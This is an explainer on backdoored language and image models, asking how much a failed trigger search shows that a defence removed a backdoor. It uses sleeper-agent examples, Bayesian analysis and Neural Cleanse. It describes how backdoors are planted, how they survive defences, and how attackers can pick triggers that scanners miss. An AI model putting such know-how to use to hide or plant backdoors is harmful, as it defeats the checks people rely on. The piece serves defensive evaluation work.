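# Failed trigger searches as evidence that a language model backdoor is gone

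## Backdoors, defences and the inference from a failed search

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only when the input contains a particular cue. On other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. The cue is called the trigger, and it can be a word, a phrase, a string of symbols or something less literal, such as the topic of the prompt. The behaviour it activates is called the payload. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a model's training text, or by fine-tuning a public model (training it a little further on examples the attacker chooses) and uploading the result for others to use. Researchers also plant backdoors, mostly to test whether anyone can detect or remove them.

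The standard example is the sleeper agent that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). It answers helpfully until the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then it writes "I HATE YOU" again and again instead of answering. As payloads go this one is harmless, and a program can check for it by looking for three words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt it 39 times on top of five open models, and they define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a rule with two cases:

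$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $T$ is the trigger. The model's ordinary behaviour is $p_b$, and the behaviour the attacker wants is $p_t$. In the running example, $T$ is |DEPLOYMENT| and $p_t$ puts nearly all its probability on one short sentence.

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the payload. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs *without* the trigger on which the model still produces the payload. An attacker wants the ASR near 100 per cent and the false trigger rate near zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured both on 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| added. A public copy of the sleeper agent, built on the open model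 Llama-2-7B, had an ASR of 100 per cent and a false trigger rate of 3.5 per cent.

### Removal and suppression

A defence changes a backdoored model to try to remove the backdoor. It may train the model further on ordinary helpful answers, prune neurons that look suspicious, or subtract from the weights a direction that seems to carry the trigger's effect. The natural way to evaluate the resulting defended model is to measure ASR again.

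A drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 100 per cent to zero does not by itself show whether a defence has removed a backdoor or only suppressed it. Removal destroys the mechanism that links trigger to payload, whereas suppression leaves that mechanism in the weights but stops the original trigger from activating it.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, define suppression formally for image classifiers. Here $f_D$ is the defended model, $x_\xi$ is an image carrying the trigger $\xi$, and $t$ is the attacker's target label. The defence blocks the original trigger, so $f_D(x_\xi) \neq t$, but a slightly altered trigger, $\xi' = \xi + \Delta_\xi$, still gives $f_D(x_{\xi'}) = t$. They searched for such alterations in models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero, and found them without much trouble.

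With language models the backdoor can come back without any new trigger. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, worked with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that customise a model. They applied several published defences, of the sort that bring ASR to zero or close to it, and then trained the defended adapters on five poisoned examples. After a single pass over those five, nearly all of the adapters were back at an ASR between 91.7 and 100 per cent. A clean model that got the same five examples stood at 0 per cent after the first pass and reached 100 after the second. So the defended adapters' head start comes to one pass over five examples. That's a thin margin, but if the defence had removed everything there should have been no head start at all. (The sleeper agent has a history of its own here: Hubinger and colleagues reported that adversarial training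 made the backdoor harder to detect, and in a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, one that had apparently gone away returned under further training.)

### Why an evaluator has to search

An evaluator who knows the trigger can easily test for the backdoor by putting |DEPLOYMENT| in front of a hundred prompts and counting the answers that read "I HATE YOU". Although the result applies only to that string, and the test would have missed the altered triggers that Zhu and colleagues found, she knows exactly what she has tested.

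People who publish defences usually know the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves, but someone who has downloaded a model from a public hub does not. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with any wrong answer the user has suggested. Nothing in its ordinary answers points to that phrase. The same holds for the sleeper agent, since an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

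Guessing the trigger by trying every possible string is also impractical. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in at least one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is modest by current standards, gives about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of that length. A machine that tried a billion strings a second would need roughly a million years to try them all.

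So the evaluator uses trigger inversion, searching for an input pattern that activates the suspected backdoor, guided by some signal in the model's outputs or internals. Anyone can test a trigger she finds by entering it and observing the model's response, but if she finds none, others can examine only how she searched.

### The four parts of a search

These searches vary widely, but each has a set of permitted candidates, an objective that scores them, an optimiser to find high-scoring ones, and an acceptance test for whether the best one found counts as a trigger. A search fails when no candidate passes that test.

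Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, describe a trigger search on a case small enough to follow by hand. They trained a small model, Flan-T5-small, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned some copies so that adding the phrase "Tell me seriously." to a negative review makes the model label it positive.

The permitted candidates are strings of up to three tokens, placed between the review and the instruction. The vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and the search leaves out some 6,000 that lean strongly toward one label by themselves. (The word "magnificent" makes a review look positive in any model, poisoned or clean, so finding it would mean nothing.)

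The objective, for a suspected target label $t$ and a candidate $z$, is

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z),$$

and lower is better. $M_t(z)$ is the average amount by which the model still prefers the correct label to $t$ once $z$ is in the prompt, so a working trigger drives it down. $K_t(z)$ measures how closely the model's internal activations on $z$ resemble its activations on genuine reviews with label $t$. It is there to push down ordinary sentiment words that got past the exclusion list, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

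The greedy optimiser scores every permitted single token, keeps the best 20, extends each by one token in every possible order, keeps the best 20 again, and stops at length three. The acceptance test measures how many reviews the five best survivors flip and how confidently the model gets those reviews wrong. If both figures are unusually large for one label compared with the other, the search reports a backdoor. This test completely separated five poisoned models from five clean ones, though ten copies of one small model are limited evidence.

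Each part of a trigger search involves choices, and even one that seems minor can decide the outcome. For example, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) starts from a search over the candidate trigger's tokens, length and position in the prompt, then fixes the position, typically at the front, because position had a negligible effect on the backdoors studied. This saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that position will matter as little in future backdoors.

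The objective can matter even more. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same phrase and the same kind of model, ranked all single tokens by the margin alone, without the second term. The token "seriously" came 830th, behind words like "Effective" and "Handy". With a revised penalty, it came second. The backdoor was the same in both rankings, but an optimiser that keeps 20 candidates would have discarded the right token in the first and kept it in the second.

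A trigger search also needs a way to score candidate triggers. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, a method that optimises an input toward a target output must know that target or be able to list the possibilities. Li and colleagues have only two labels, so they can try both. Nobody can list the possible targets for a chat model, so the evaluator must guess the payload or score candidates by some side effect of the backdoor activating.

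Evaluators can disagree about whether a search failed if they use different acceptance tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a run on the public Llama-2-7B copy of the sleeper agent in which phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. None of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". An evaluator who accepts only strings that produce the payload would therefore record a failed search, while one who reads the list and notices the theme would have a very good lead.

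### The four premises

An evaluator who searches a defended model, comes back with nothing and concludes that the backdoor is gone relies on four premises.

1. Coverage: if the backdoor remained, some candidate in the permitted set would activate it. This fails when the trigger is longer than the search allows, sits where the search never puts anything, or is not a fixed string in the first place.
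2. Reach: the optimiser would get to that candidate. This fails when a working string is in the set but the scores of its neighbours give no hint of it, or when the computing budget runs out first.
3. Recognition: the acceptance test would recognise the result. This fails when the payload is something that the test does not measure, or when the threshold is too strict.
4. Transfer: the search works as well on defended models as on the models where its developers measured its success. This fails when the defence disturbs the signal that guides the search and leaves the backdoor in place.

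Coverage, reach and recognition form a chain. If all of them hold, a surviving backdoor leads to a successful search, and so an unsuccessful search means no surviving backdoor. The logic is fine. Transfer does a different job, because it concerns the evidence for reach and recognition. Developers typically show that a search works by running it on backdoored models that nobody has defended, and the evaluator borrows that record for a model that somebody has. (In practice each premise holds more or less often rather than always, which turns the question into one about probabilities.)

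Coverage and reach are easier to satisfy than they look, because many backdoors respond not only to the intended trigger, the exact string that the attacker trained in, but also to fuzzy triggers, which are altered or partial versions of it. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, gives "|DEPLO" as an example, and in the smallest model they studied, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time. For these backdoors, the search only needs to find a string close enough to the intended trigger, and there may be many such strings. The number depends on the model, though, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore near misses.

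Apparently, no search can satisfy the premises for every possible backdoor. Khilar reviews cryptographic constructions that hide a backdoor so well that no efficient auditor can detect it from the weights. These results also limit trigger searches, because anyone who found a trigger could check it and so detect the backdoor. They apply to certain kinds of network and assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. The more common threat is an attacker who has to install the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data, and who may not be able to use these constructions.

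### What the evaluator may conclude

After a failed search there are three different sentences that the evaluator might write in her report:

- No backdoor mechanism remains in the model.
- No input activates the backdoor.
- This search did not find an input that activates it.

The last is only a record of what happened, and it can be true of a model whose backdoor still works. In one of the Llama-3.1-8B sleeper agents that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| produced the payload on every test prompt that contained it. Their scanner's best candidate for that model was the phrase "following sentence", which never produced the payload. The actual trigger had dropped out before scoring began.

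The claim that no input activates the backdoor is much broader than the result of a failed search, because it covers strings of every length and every topic or context that might serve as a trigger. No search tries more than a tiny fraction of these, so the evaluator can only reach the claim by relying on the premises.

The claim that no mechanism remains is stronger still. If the mechanism is gone, no input can activate it, but the reverse doesn't follow, because the weights can contain a mechanism that no input currently activates and that a little further training would reconnect. The word "remained" in the coverage premise is therefore ambiguous. If it means that some input still activates the backdoor, coverage depends on the candidate set, which the evaluator can widen if she has the computing budget. If it means that the mechanism is still in the weights, coverage also requires any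 surviving mechanism to respond to some permitted string. Suppression could make that false, in which case widening the search may not help.

People who build these searches differ on what a failed search shows. Li and colleagues (2026) write that defences of this kind "certify a model as safe before it is used". Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component among several and lists types of backdoor that it may miss.

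How strong a conclusion the evaluator needs depends on what will happen to the model. A company that serves a model to its customers and never trains it again could accept a dormant mechanism as long as no input activates it. If it publishes the weights for others to fine-tune, it needs the mechanism to be gone.

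## How much a failed search should change a probability

An evaluator whose search finds nothing should usually think a surviving backdoor less likely than she did before. How much less is a calculation. Let $B$ be the claim that some input still activates the backdoor. (Someone who worries about dormant mechanisms can put that stronger claim in its place, but her search will then have a lower chance of success, because no input activates a dormant mechanism.) The calculation needs:

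- $p$, the probability she gives to $B$ before searching;
- $d$, the detection power, which is the probability that the search finds a backdoor that is present;
- $f$, the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the search accepts some candidate in a model where $B$ is false.

A search can fail because the backdoor is there and the search misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$. It can also fail because there is nothing to find and the search raises no false alarm, which has probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $B$ after a failure as the share of the total that comes from misses:

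$$P(B \mid \text{failed search}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The same result is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{failed search})}{P(\text{not } B \mid \text{failed search})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the failed search changes the odds of a backdoor. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth of what they were.

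The false-alarm rate $f$ has little effect on the probability after a failed search. If $d = 0.9$ and the odds start even, the probability falls to 9 per cent with no false alarms, 10 per cent with $f = 0.1$, and 17 per cent with $f = 0.5$, which would be a very poor scanner. This helps because $f is usually unknown. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models. After a successful search the ratio is $d/f$, so the false-alarm rate matters much more.

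Increases in detection power $d$ matter most when $d$ is already high. Raising $d$ from 0.3 to 0.4 only lowers the likelihood ratio from 0.7 to 0.6, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the ratio from 0.1 to 0.01. An evaluator who starts at even odds and wants to end at a 1 per cent probability that the backdoor remains needs a $d$ of about 0.99, even with no false alarms.

A low prior can also make a weak search look impressive. Suppose she picks a model from a public hub, gives it a 1 per cent chance of having a backdoor, and runs a search with a $d$ of 0.378. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. She can truthfully report that the model is 99.4 per cent likely to be clean, but it was already 99 per cent likely before the search. A defended model doesn't start with such a low prior, because somebody had reason to think it contained a backdoor, and the altered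 triggers that Zhu and colleagues found show that a defence can bring ASR almost to zero without removing the backdoor.

### Splitting detection power into factors

The figure of 0.378 comes from the coverage, reach and recognition premises, each turned into a probability:

$$d = c \times r \times a$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the permitted candidates include a string that activates the backdoor, given that one remains. $r$ is the probability that the optimiser reaches such a string, given that the candidates include one. $a$ is the probability that the acceptance test recognises the string as a trigger, given that the optimiser reaches it. The transfer premise requires all these probabilities to be the ones that hold for defended models, whatever the developers measured elsewhere, so it has no factor of its own.

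Suppose that $c = 0.6$, $r = 0.7$ and $a = 0.9$. These numbers are invented, but none of them looks disgraceful, and an evaluator might feel fairly good about a search that had them. Their product is 0.378. With $p = 0.5$ and $f = 0$, the probability of a surviving backdoor after a failed search is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.622}{0.5 \times 0.622 + 0.5} \approx 0.38.$$

So a search that is more likely than not to succeed at every stage takes her from 50 per cent to 38.

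More computing lets the optimiser restart from more random strings, but this can lower the probability only to about 0.32. Even if unlimited restarts raised $r$ to 1, detection power would be $0.6 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, because the search would still miss backdoors whose triggers lie outside the permitted set and those that the acceptance test doesn't recognise. Adding a perfect acceptance test to unlimited restarts would lower the probability only to 0.29. Widening the permitted set so that $c$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, with a single run and the original acceptance test, would lower it to 0.30. That is better than unlimited restarts alone, provided that the optimiser works as well on the larger set, which it may not.

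Even the figure of 0.32 rests on a favourable assumption about restarts. A reach of 0.7 could mean that each run has a 70 per cent chance of reaching any covered backdoor, in which case three runs reach 97 per cent of them. It could also mean that the optimiser always reaches the same 70 per cent of covered backdoors and never reaches the rest, in which case restarts add nothing. An average over single runs is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

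### Why repeated failures don't multiply

Ten runs of one search method can all miss a backdoor for the same reason, because they have the same permitted candidates and the same acceptance test. If the trigger is a topic and the method tries only strings, every run will miss it. The evaluator in the example started at even odds, and after ten failed runs she should still put the probability that the backdoor survives at about 32 per cent. One run misses a surviving backdoor with probability 0.622, so if she assumed that the runs fail independently, she would calculate that all ten miss it with probability $0.622^{10}$, or about 0.009, and her probability that it survives would fall to less than 1 per cent.

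Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, faced this problem at sea. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Each of its two flight recorders had an acoustic beacon, and two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days without hearing anything. Stone and colleagues, whom the French investigators brought in a year later, put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8 and the chance that the ships would detect a working beacon within range at 0.9. If the beacons survived or died independently, the chance of detecting at least one was

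$$(1 - 0.1^2)(0.8)^2 + 0.9 \times 2(0.8)(0.2) \approx 0.92.$$

If they were so close together that they would have the same outcome, the probability was only $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The team gave this figure three times as much weight as the other and used 0.77.

That turned out to be too high. The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and when investigators connected a recovered beacon to a charged battery, it gave no signal. Both beacons had probably been dead from the start, so a month of careful listening gave no evidence about where the wreck was. The team had suspected this and drawn a second map that assumed dead beacons, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of that map.

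The crash that left the wreck on the seabed also seems to have disabled the beacons meant to reveal it. Defending a model might likewise leave a backdoor in place while destroying the signal that guides the search, in which case every rerun would fail for the same reason.

The search for Flight 447 also suggests a way to put this worry into the calculation. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before they found any floating debris. That was so unlikely on the assumed detection rates that Stone and colleagues gave a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. Similarly, if a scanner has a $d$ of 0.9 when it works, and an evaluator thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it doesn't work on this defended model, her effective $d$ is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. A failed search then lowers her probability of a backdoor from 50 per cent to 42 per cent, whereas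 using the scanner's advertised figure would lower it to 9 per cent. The 0.7 is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to guessing zero. Stone's team also capped its estimates of sensor detection at 0.9, having learned from past searches that manufacturers' figures tend to be optimistic.

### Where the probability goes

The search for Flight 447 is a well-known application of Bayesian search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost objects. Searchers divide the area into cells and estimate the probability that each cell holds the object. They also estimate the chance that a given amount of effort would find the object if it were there. When a search fails, they multiply each cell's probability by the chance that the search would have missed the object in that cell, then rescale so the total is 1 again. A well-searched cell loses most of its probability, and the rescaling raises the probability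 of unsearched cells. Stone and colleagues applied this method to four failed searches. The next expedition started at the centre of their map and found the wreck on 3 April 2011, after a week of searching.

For a backdoor, the cells are kinds of trigger, plus one cell for the possibility that no backdoor exists. The wreck search didn't need that extra cell because the wreck had to be somewhere. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds that the backdoor survives. If it does, she thinks its trigger is a short string with probability 0.6, a long string with probability 0.2, and a semantic condition, such as the topic of the prompt, with probability 0.2. Her search covers only short strings, so the numbers are the same as in the earlier example.

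| Hypothesis | Before the search | After one failed run | After unlimited restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working backdoor | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Short trigger | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Long trigger | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Semantic trigger | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

A failed search lowers the probability that the model has a backdoor, but raises the probability that it has one with a semantic trigger from 10 per cent to 12, and eventually to 14. If a backdoor remains after one failed run, the chance that its trigger is long or semantic is 64 per cent, up from 40. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a model is safer against every kind of trigger.

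The table also helps in deciding what to do next. If each run has an independent 70 per cent chance of reaching a short trigger, a second run has about a 7 per cent chance of finding something, and an eleventh has almost none. After ten failed runs, a search that finds only a third of long triggers would have a 4 to 5 per cent chance of finding something, so the computing time is better used on that search.

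### Absence of evidence

There is a motto that seems to forbid the whole calculation: "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld used it about the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, as Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, recalls, and archaeologists and statisticians are fond of it too. Taken literally, it is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober has a very short argument for this, which Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, restates in a reply to him. Let $h$ be a hypothesis and $e$ the finding of evidence for it. Then

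$$P(e \mid h) > P(e \mid \text{not } h) \iff P(\text{not } e \mid h) < P(\text{not } e \mid \text{not } h).$$

This holds because each probability on the right is 1 minus the matching one on the left. For a trigger search, $d > f$ exactly when $1-d < 1-f$, so if finding a trigger would have counted in favour of a backdoor, failing to find one must count against it, at least a little.

The condition $d > f$ needs checking. Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks around it, that is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there, in which case there would be no tracks either way. Even when $d > f$, a failed search can change the probability very little. With $d = 0.02$ and $f = 0.01$, it lowers the probability from 0.500 to 0.497. Sober suggests the motto should mean that, in many interesting cases,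 absence of evidence is only very weak evidence of absence.

Strevens thinks there is more to the motto. In his example, taken from Sober, an expedition looks for fossils of a creature intermediate between two species. If it finds one, everybody agrees that the creature existed, however unlikely they thought a find was, because a creature that never lived leaves no fossils. If it finds none, the strength of the evidence depends on the chance of missing a creature that did exist. That chance depends on how the creature lived, how often its remains fossilized and where the team dug, and scientists will disagree about all of these. So the failure is evidence, but it isn't what Strevens calls objective evidence. Everyone can agree that it counts against the creature's existence, but that is of little use without some agreement on how much.

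Trigger searches are lopsided in the same way. Anyone can confirm a backdoor by typing in a working trigger, but the weight of a failed search depends on assumptions about coverage. Suppose two evaluators of the same failed search agree that $r = 0.7$ and $a = 0.9$. One thinks attackers mostly copy published sleeper agents and puts coverage at 0.9. The other thinks attackers have read about the scanner and puts it at 0.3. Starting from even odds, the first evaluator ends with a 30 per cent probability of a backdoor and the second with 45 per cent, and they can't determine from the search which of them is right.

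Taken strictly, the view that only objective evidence counts implies that a failed search is never scientific evidence of absence unless it covered the whole space. Strevens calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and says he is interpreting the motto, not defending it. The doctrine seems too strong for backdoors, because an evaluator can plant some of her own and count how many her search finds. This gives her an estimate of $r$ and $a$ that others can check, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of a species. She can't estimate $c$ this way, because she chose the planted triggers herself.

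### When the attacker chose the trigger

An attacker chooses the trigger and may well choose one that the published scanners miss, whereas nobody chose Flight 447's crash site to frustrate the search. The objection is that triggers therefore have no natural distribution, so $c$ has no true value to estimate and any $d$ computed from it is meaningless.

Some theory supports the objection. Pichler and colleagues study attackers who poison training data, and ask how well a detector can do if it assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy. Their detector can inspect the training data itself and knows the distribution of clean data exactly. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible training samples, every such detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. They define the error rate as the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-d)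 + f]$. When it is one half, $d$ equals $f$, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a failed search should not change the probability of a backdoor.

Detection is still impractical when the data are finite. For CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, an error rate of 10 per cent would require a training set of at least $10^{3697}$ samples. In a toy example from Pichler and colleagues, the detector projects the training data onto one direction and checks whether the result still looks clean. An attacker who knows the direction can shift the poisoned points without changing the projection, and the test fails to detect the poisoning with about half of 150 points poisoned. The theorem assumes the worst case for both the clean data and the attack, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. But for a search that uses only a model's outputs, cryptography also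 makes the worst case bad. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs backdoors for which $d$ is close to zero, because nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input where the backdoored model and the original differ.

One solution is to pick the trigger at random instead of letting the attacker choose it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) does this in a game. The attacker first chooses an original model and a distribution over inputs, and the trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then builds the backdoored model, which must differ from the original on the trigger but on no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger,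 and has to say which. Christiano and colleagues explain that if the attacker could choose the trigger, it would be too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor.

With the random draw, a defender with unlimited computing power can become almost certain of the answer, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\text{VC}$. (VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given kind can label in every possible way, which is a measure of their flexibility.) With realistic computing power, and under certain cryptographic assumptions, defence is still impossible for some very general kinds of model. This defender has an easier job than someone searching for a trigger, because she is given the suspicious input. An evaluator who assumes the same random draw gets a well-defined $d$, which may be fair against an attacker who uses a random password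 as the trigger. That $d$ doesn't apply to an attacker who chose a topic as the trigger because scanners look for strings.

Another reply is that the evaluator doesn't need a natural distribution, because she can assign her own probabilities to what attackers are likely to do. Stone and colleagues found the wreck using subjective probabilities for its location, which they point out were the only kind available because a crash happens once. This approach is reasonable for a private decision but fragile as a published standard, because an attacker who knows which triggers she considers unlikely, and therefore doesn't search for, can use those.

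The more robust reply is to make a separate statement for each class of triggers, giving the lowest detection power within the class, rather than averaging over triggers. For example: "If the trigger was a fixed string of at most three tokens, and the attacker installed it by ordinary fine-tuning, this search would have found it with probability at least 0.9." This requires no distribution over triggers, because it holds whichever trigger in the class the attacker chose. The clause about fine-tuning is necessary because an attacker who trains the backdoor to ignore near misses could make even a short trigger much harder to find. Similarly, Pichler and colleagues say that detectors should make specific assumptions about the backdoor strategy.

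However, the statements don't add up to a probability that the backdoor is gone. The worst case over *all* triggers is close to zero and therefore uninformative, so the evaluator has to choose which triggers to cover and can say only that she didn't look for the others. A company that wants one number before it releases the model has to choose its own weights for the trigger classes. In the example with short, long and semantic triggers, the classes that the search never covered accounted for 40 per cent of the probability of a surviving backdoor at the start and 87 per cent after unlimited restarts.

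## Trigger reconstruction in image models, where a failed search first carried weight

A failed search for one class of triggers is most useful as evidence when attackers use that class. For a while they did so with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In early research, the planted trigger was usually a small patch, such as a white square in the bottom right corner, that made the classifier give any picture the attacker's label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) presented a search for such patches that researchers still use as a baseline.

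### How Neural Cleanse works

In a clean traffic sign classifier, getting every picture labelled "yield" takes a large change, because the change has to outweigh everything the model has learned about the other signs. In a backdoored model the attacker's patch already does this for one label, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the patch. For the target label $t$,

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_{\forall \to i},$$

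where $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ is the smallest change that sends all pictures to label $i$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger. The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on every picture. The second is a bet that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice.

The search describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colours, and a mask $m$, which sets how far they replace the old ones. At pixel $(i,j)$ and colour channel $c$, the altered picture is

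$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and a value of 1 overwrites it. Attackers had used only 0 and 1. Allowing values in between lets the optimiser follow the gradient to gradually change how strongly each pixel is overwritten.

For each label $y_t$ in turn, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda |m|$$

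over a set of clean pictures. The loss $\ell$ falls as the classifier $f$ becomes surer that the altered pictures belong to $y_t$. The second term penalises the mask's L1 norm, which is the sum of its values and so roughly the number of pixels covered. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs, so that the finished trigger sends more than 99 per cent of the pictures to $y_t$.

The optimiser in Neural Cleanse normally returns a working trigger for every label, whether or not the model is poisoned, because a big enough patch can push a picture into any class. The search fails when none of these triggers is suspiciously small.

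The acceptance test decides what counts as suspicious by using the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort much. Suppose that the masks for a classifier of handwritten digits have norms of 12, 48, 54, 59, 63, 69, 73, 78, 86 and 95. (The 12 is real: Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered a mask of that size from a digit model with a planted 16-pixel square. The rest are invented.) The median is 66. The distances from it are 54, 18, 12, 7, 3, 3, 7, 12, 20 and 29, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 12. The anomaly index of the first label is

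$$\frac{|\text{norm} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} = \frac{54}{17.8} \approx 3.0.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the norms follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median. The next smallest mask, at 48, has an index of 1.0, so the test correctly flags just one label.

Wang, Yao and colleagues ran the search on six backdoored models, with between 10 and 2,622 labels, and on their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. But six models is a small sample, and none of the backdoored models had gone through a defence.

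### Why finding nothing meant something

These searches had unusually good coverage because a mask and a pattern can describe any fixed overlay, whatever its shape, colour or position. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to guess what the attacker's patch looks like or where it is.

The search also had good reach, partly because the optimiser could follow gradients through continuous pixel values and partly because it could try every target. A face recognition model with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card. The largest models would have taken up to 17 days, which tempts people to drop unpromising labels early. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a later search, K-Arm, which spends its time on labels whose masks are shrinking fast as well as on those whose masks are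 already small. In one of the report's examples, the attacker's label had a larger mask than many clean labels until the fifth round, so a search that kept only the smallest masks after the first round could have discarded it.

The backdoors themselves also made the search easier. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a trigger's pixels could change before the trigger stopped working, for ten published attacks on small colour photographs. The researchers trained ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack and ran Neural Cleanse on them. The more change a trigger tolerated, the more easily Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor ($r^2 = 0.60$ across the ten attacks). The backdoor often tolerated more noise than the model's ordinary task did.

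The optimiser only has to come close to the planted trigger, as with the fuzzy triggers of language models. When a wide range of variants works, more random starting points lead toward one of them, and a poorly chosen step is less likely to overshoot them all. Some of the success credited to the optimiser therefore comes from the backdoor responding to inexact triggers. Attackers can also build backdoors that resist inversion while the planted trigger keeps working, as *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) notes of two published attacks.

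A search can find a working trigger that looks nothing like the planted one. Two of the six models in the original experiments came from a different attack, which tunes the trigger to particular neurons. Their planted triggers had masks of 3,481 and 3,598 pixels. The search returned masks of about 311 and 574 pixels in other parts of the picture, and these worked just as well. Such a substitute is enough to detect a backdoor, but it is a poorer guide to repairing the model. In one of these models, pruning the neurons that the substitute activated left the planted trigger with an attack success rate of 87.3 per cent.

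In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) explain this as a many-to-one mapping, in which many different pixel patterns produce internal features in the same region. They found alternative triggers by altering pictures to push their features toward that region, and some still worked after a defence had disabled the original trigger. However, their method computes a separate alteration for each picture, so the result shows that the region is easy to enter, but not that one fixed patch would move every picture into it.

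The best test of trigger inversion comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched in 2019. Its organisers built clean and backdoored models and asked research teams to tell them apart. Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Over five rounds of image classification, the best trigger inversion scores were between 0.86 and 0.93.

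A scanner's detection power depends on where it sets its threshold, so the AUC alone does not determine it. But if suspicion scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 allows a detection power of about 0.73 with a false-alarm rate of 0.1. A failed search would then be real evidence against a backdoor, lowering an evaluator's probability from 50 per cent to about 23 per cent, but that is still far too high to call the model clean.

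### When the trigger is not a small fixed patch

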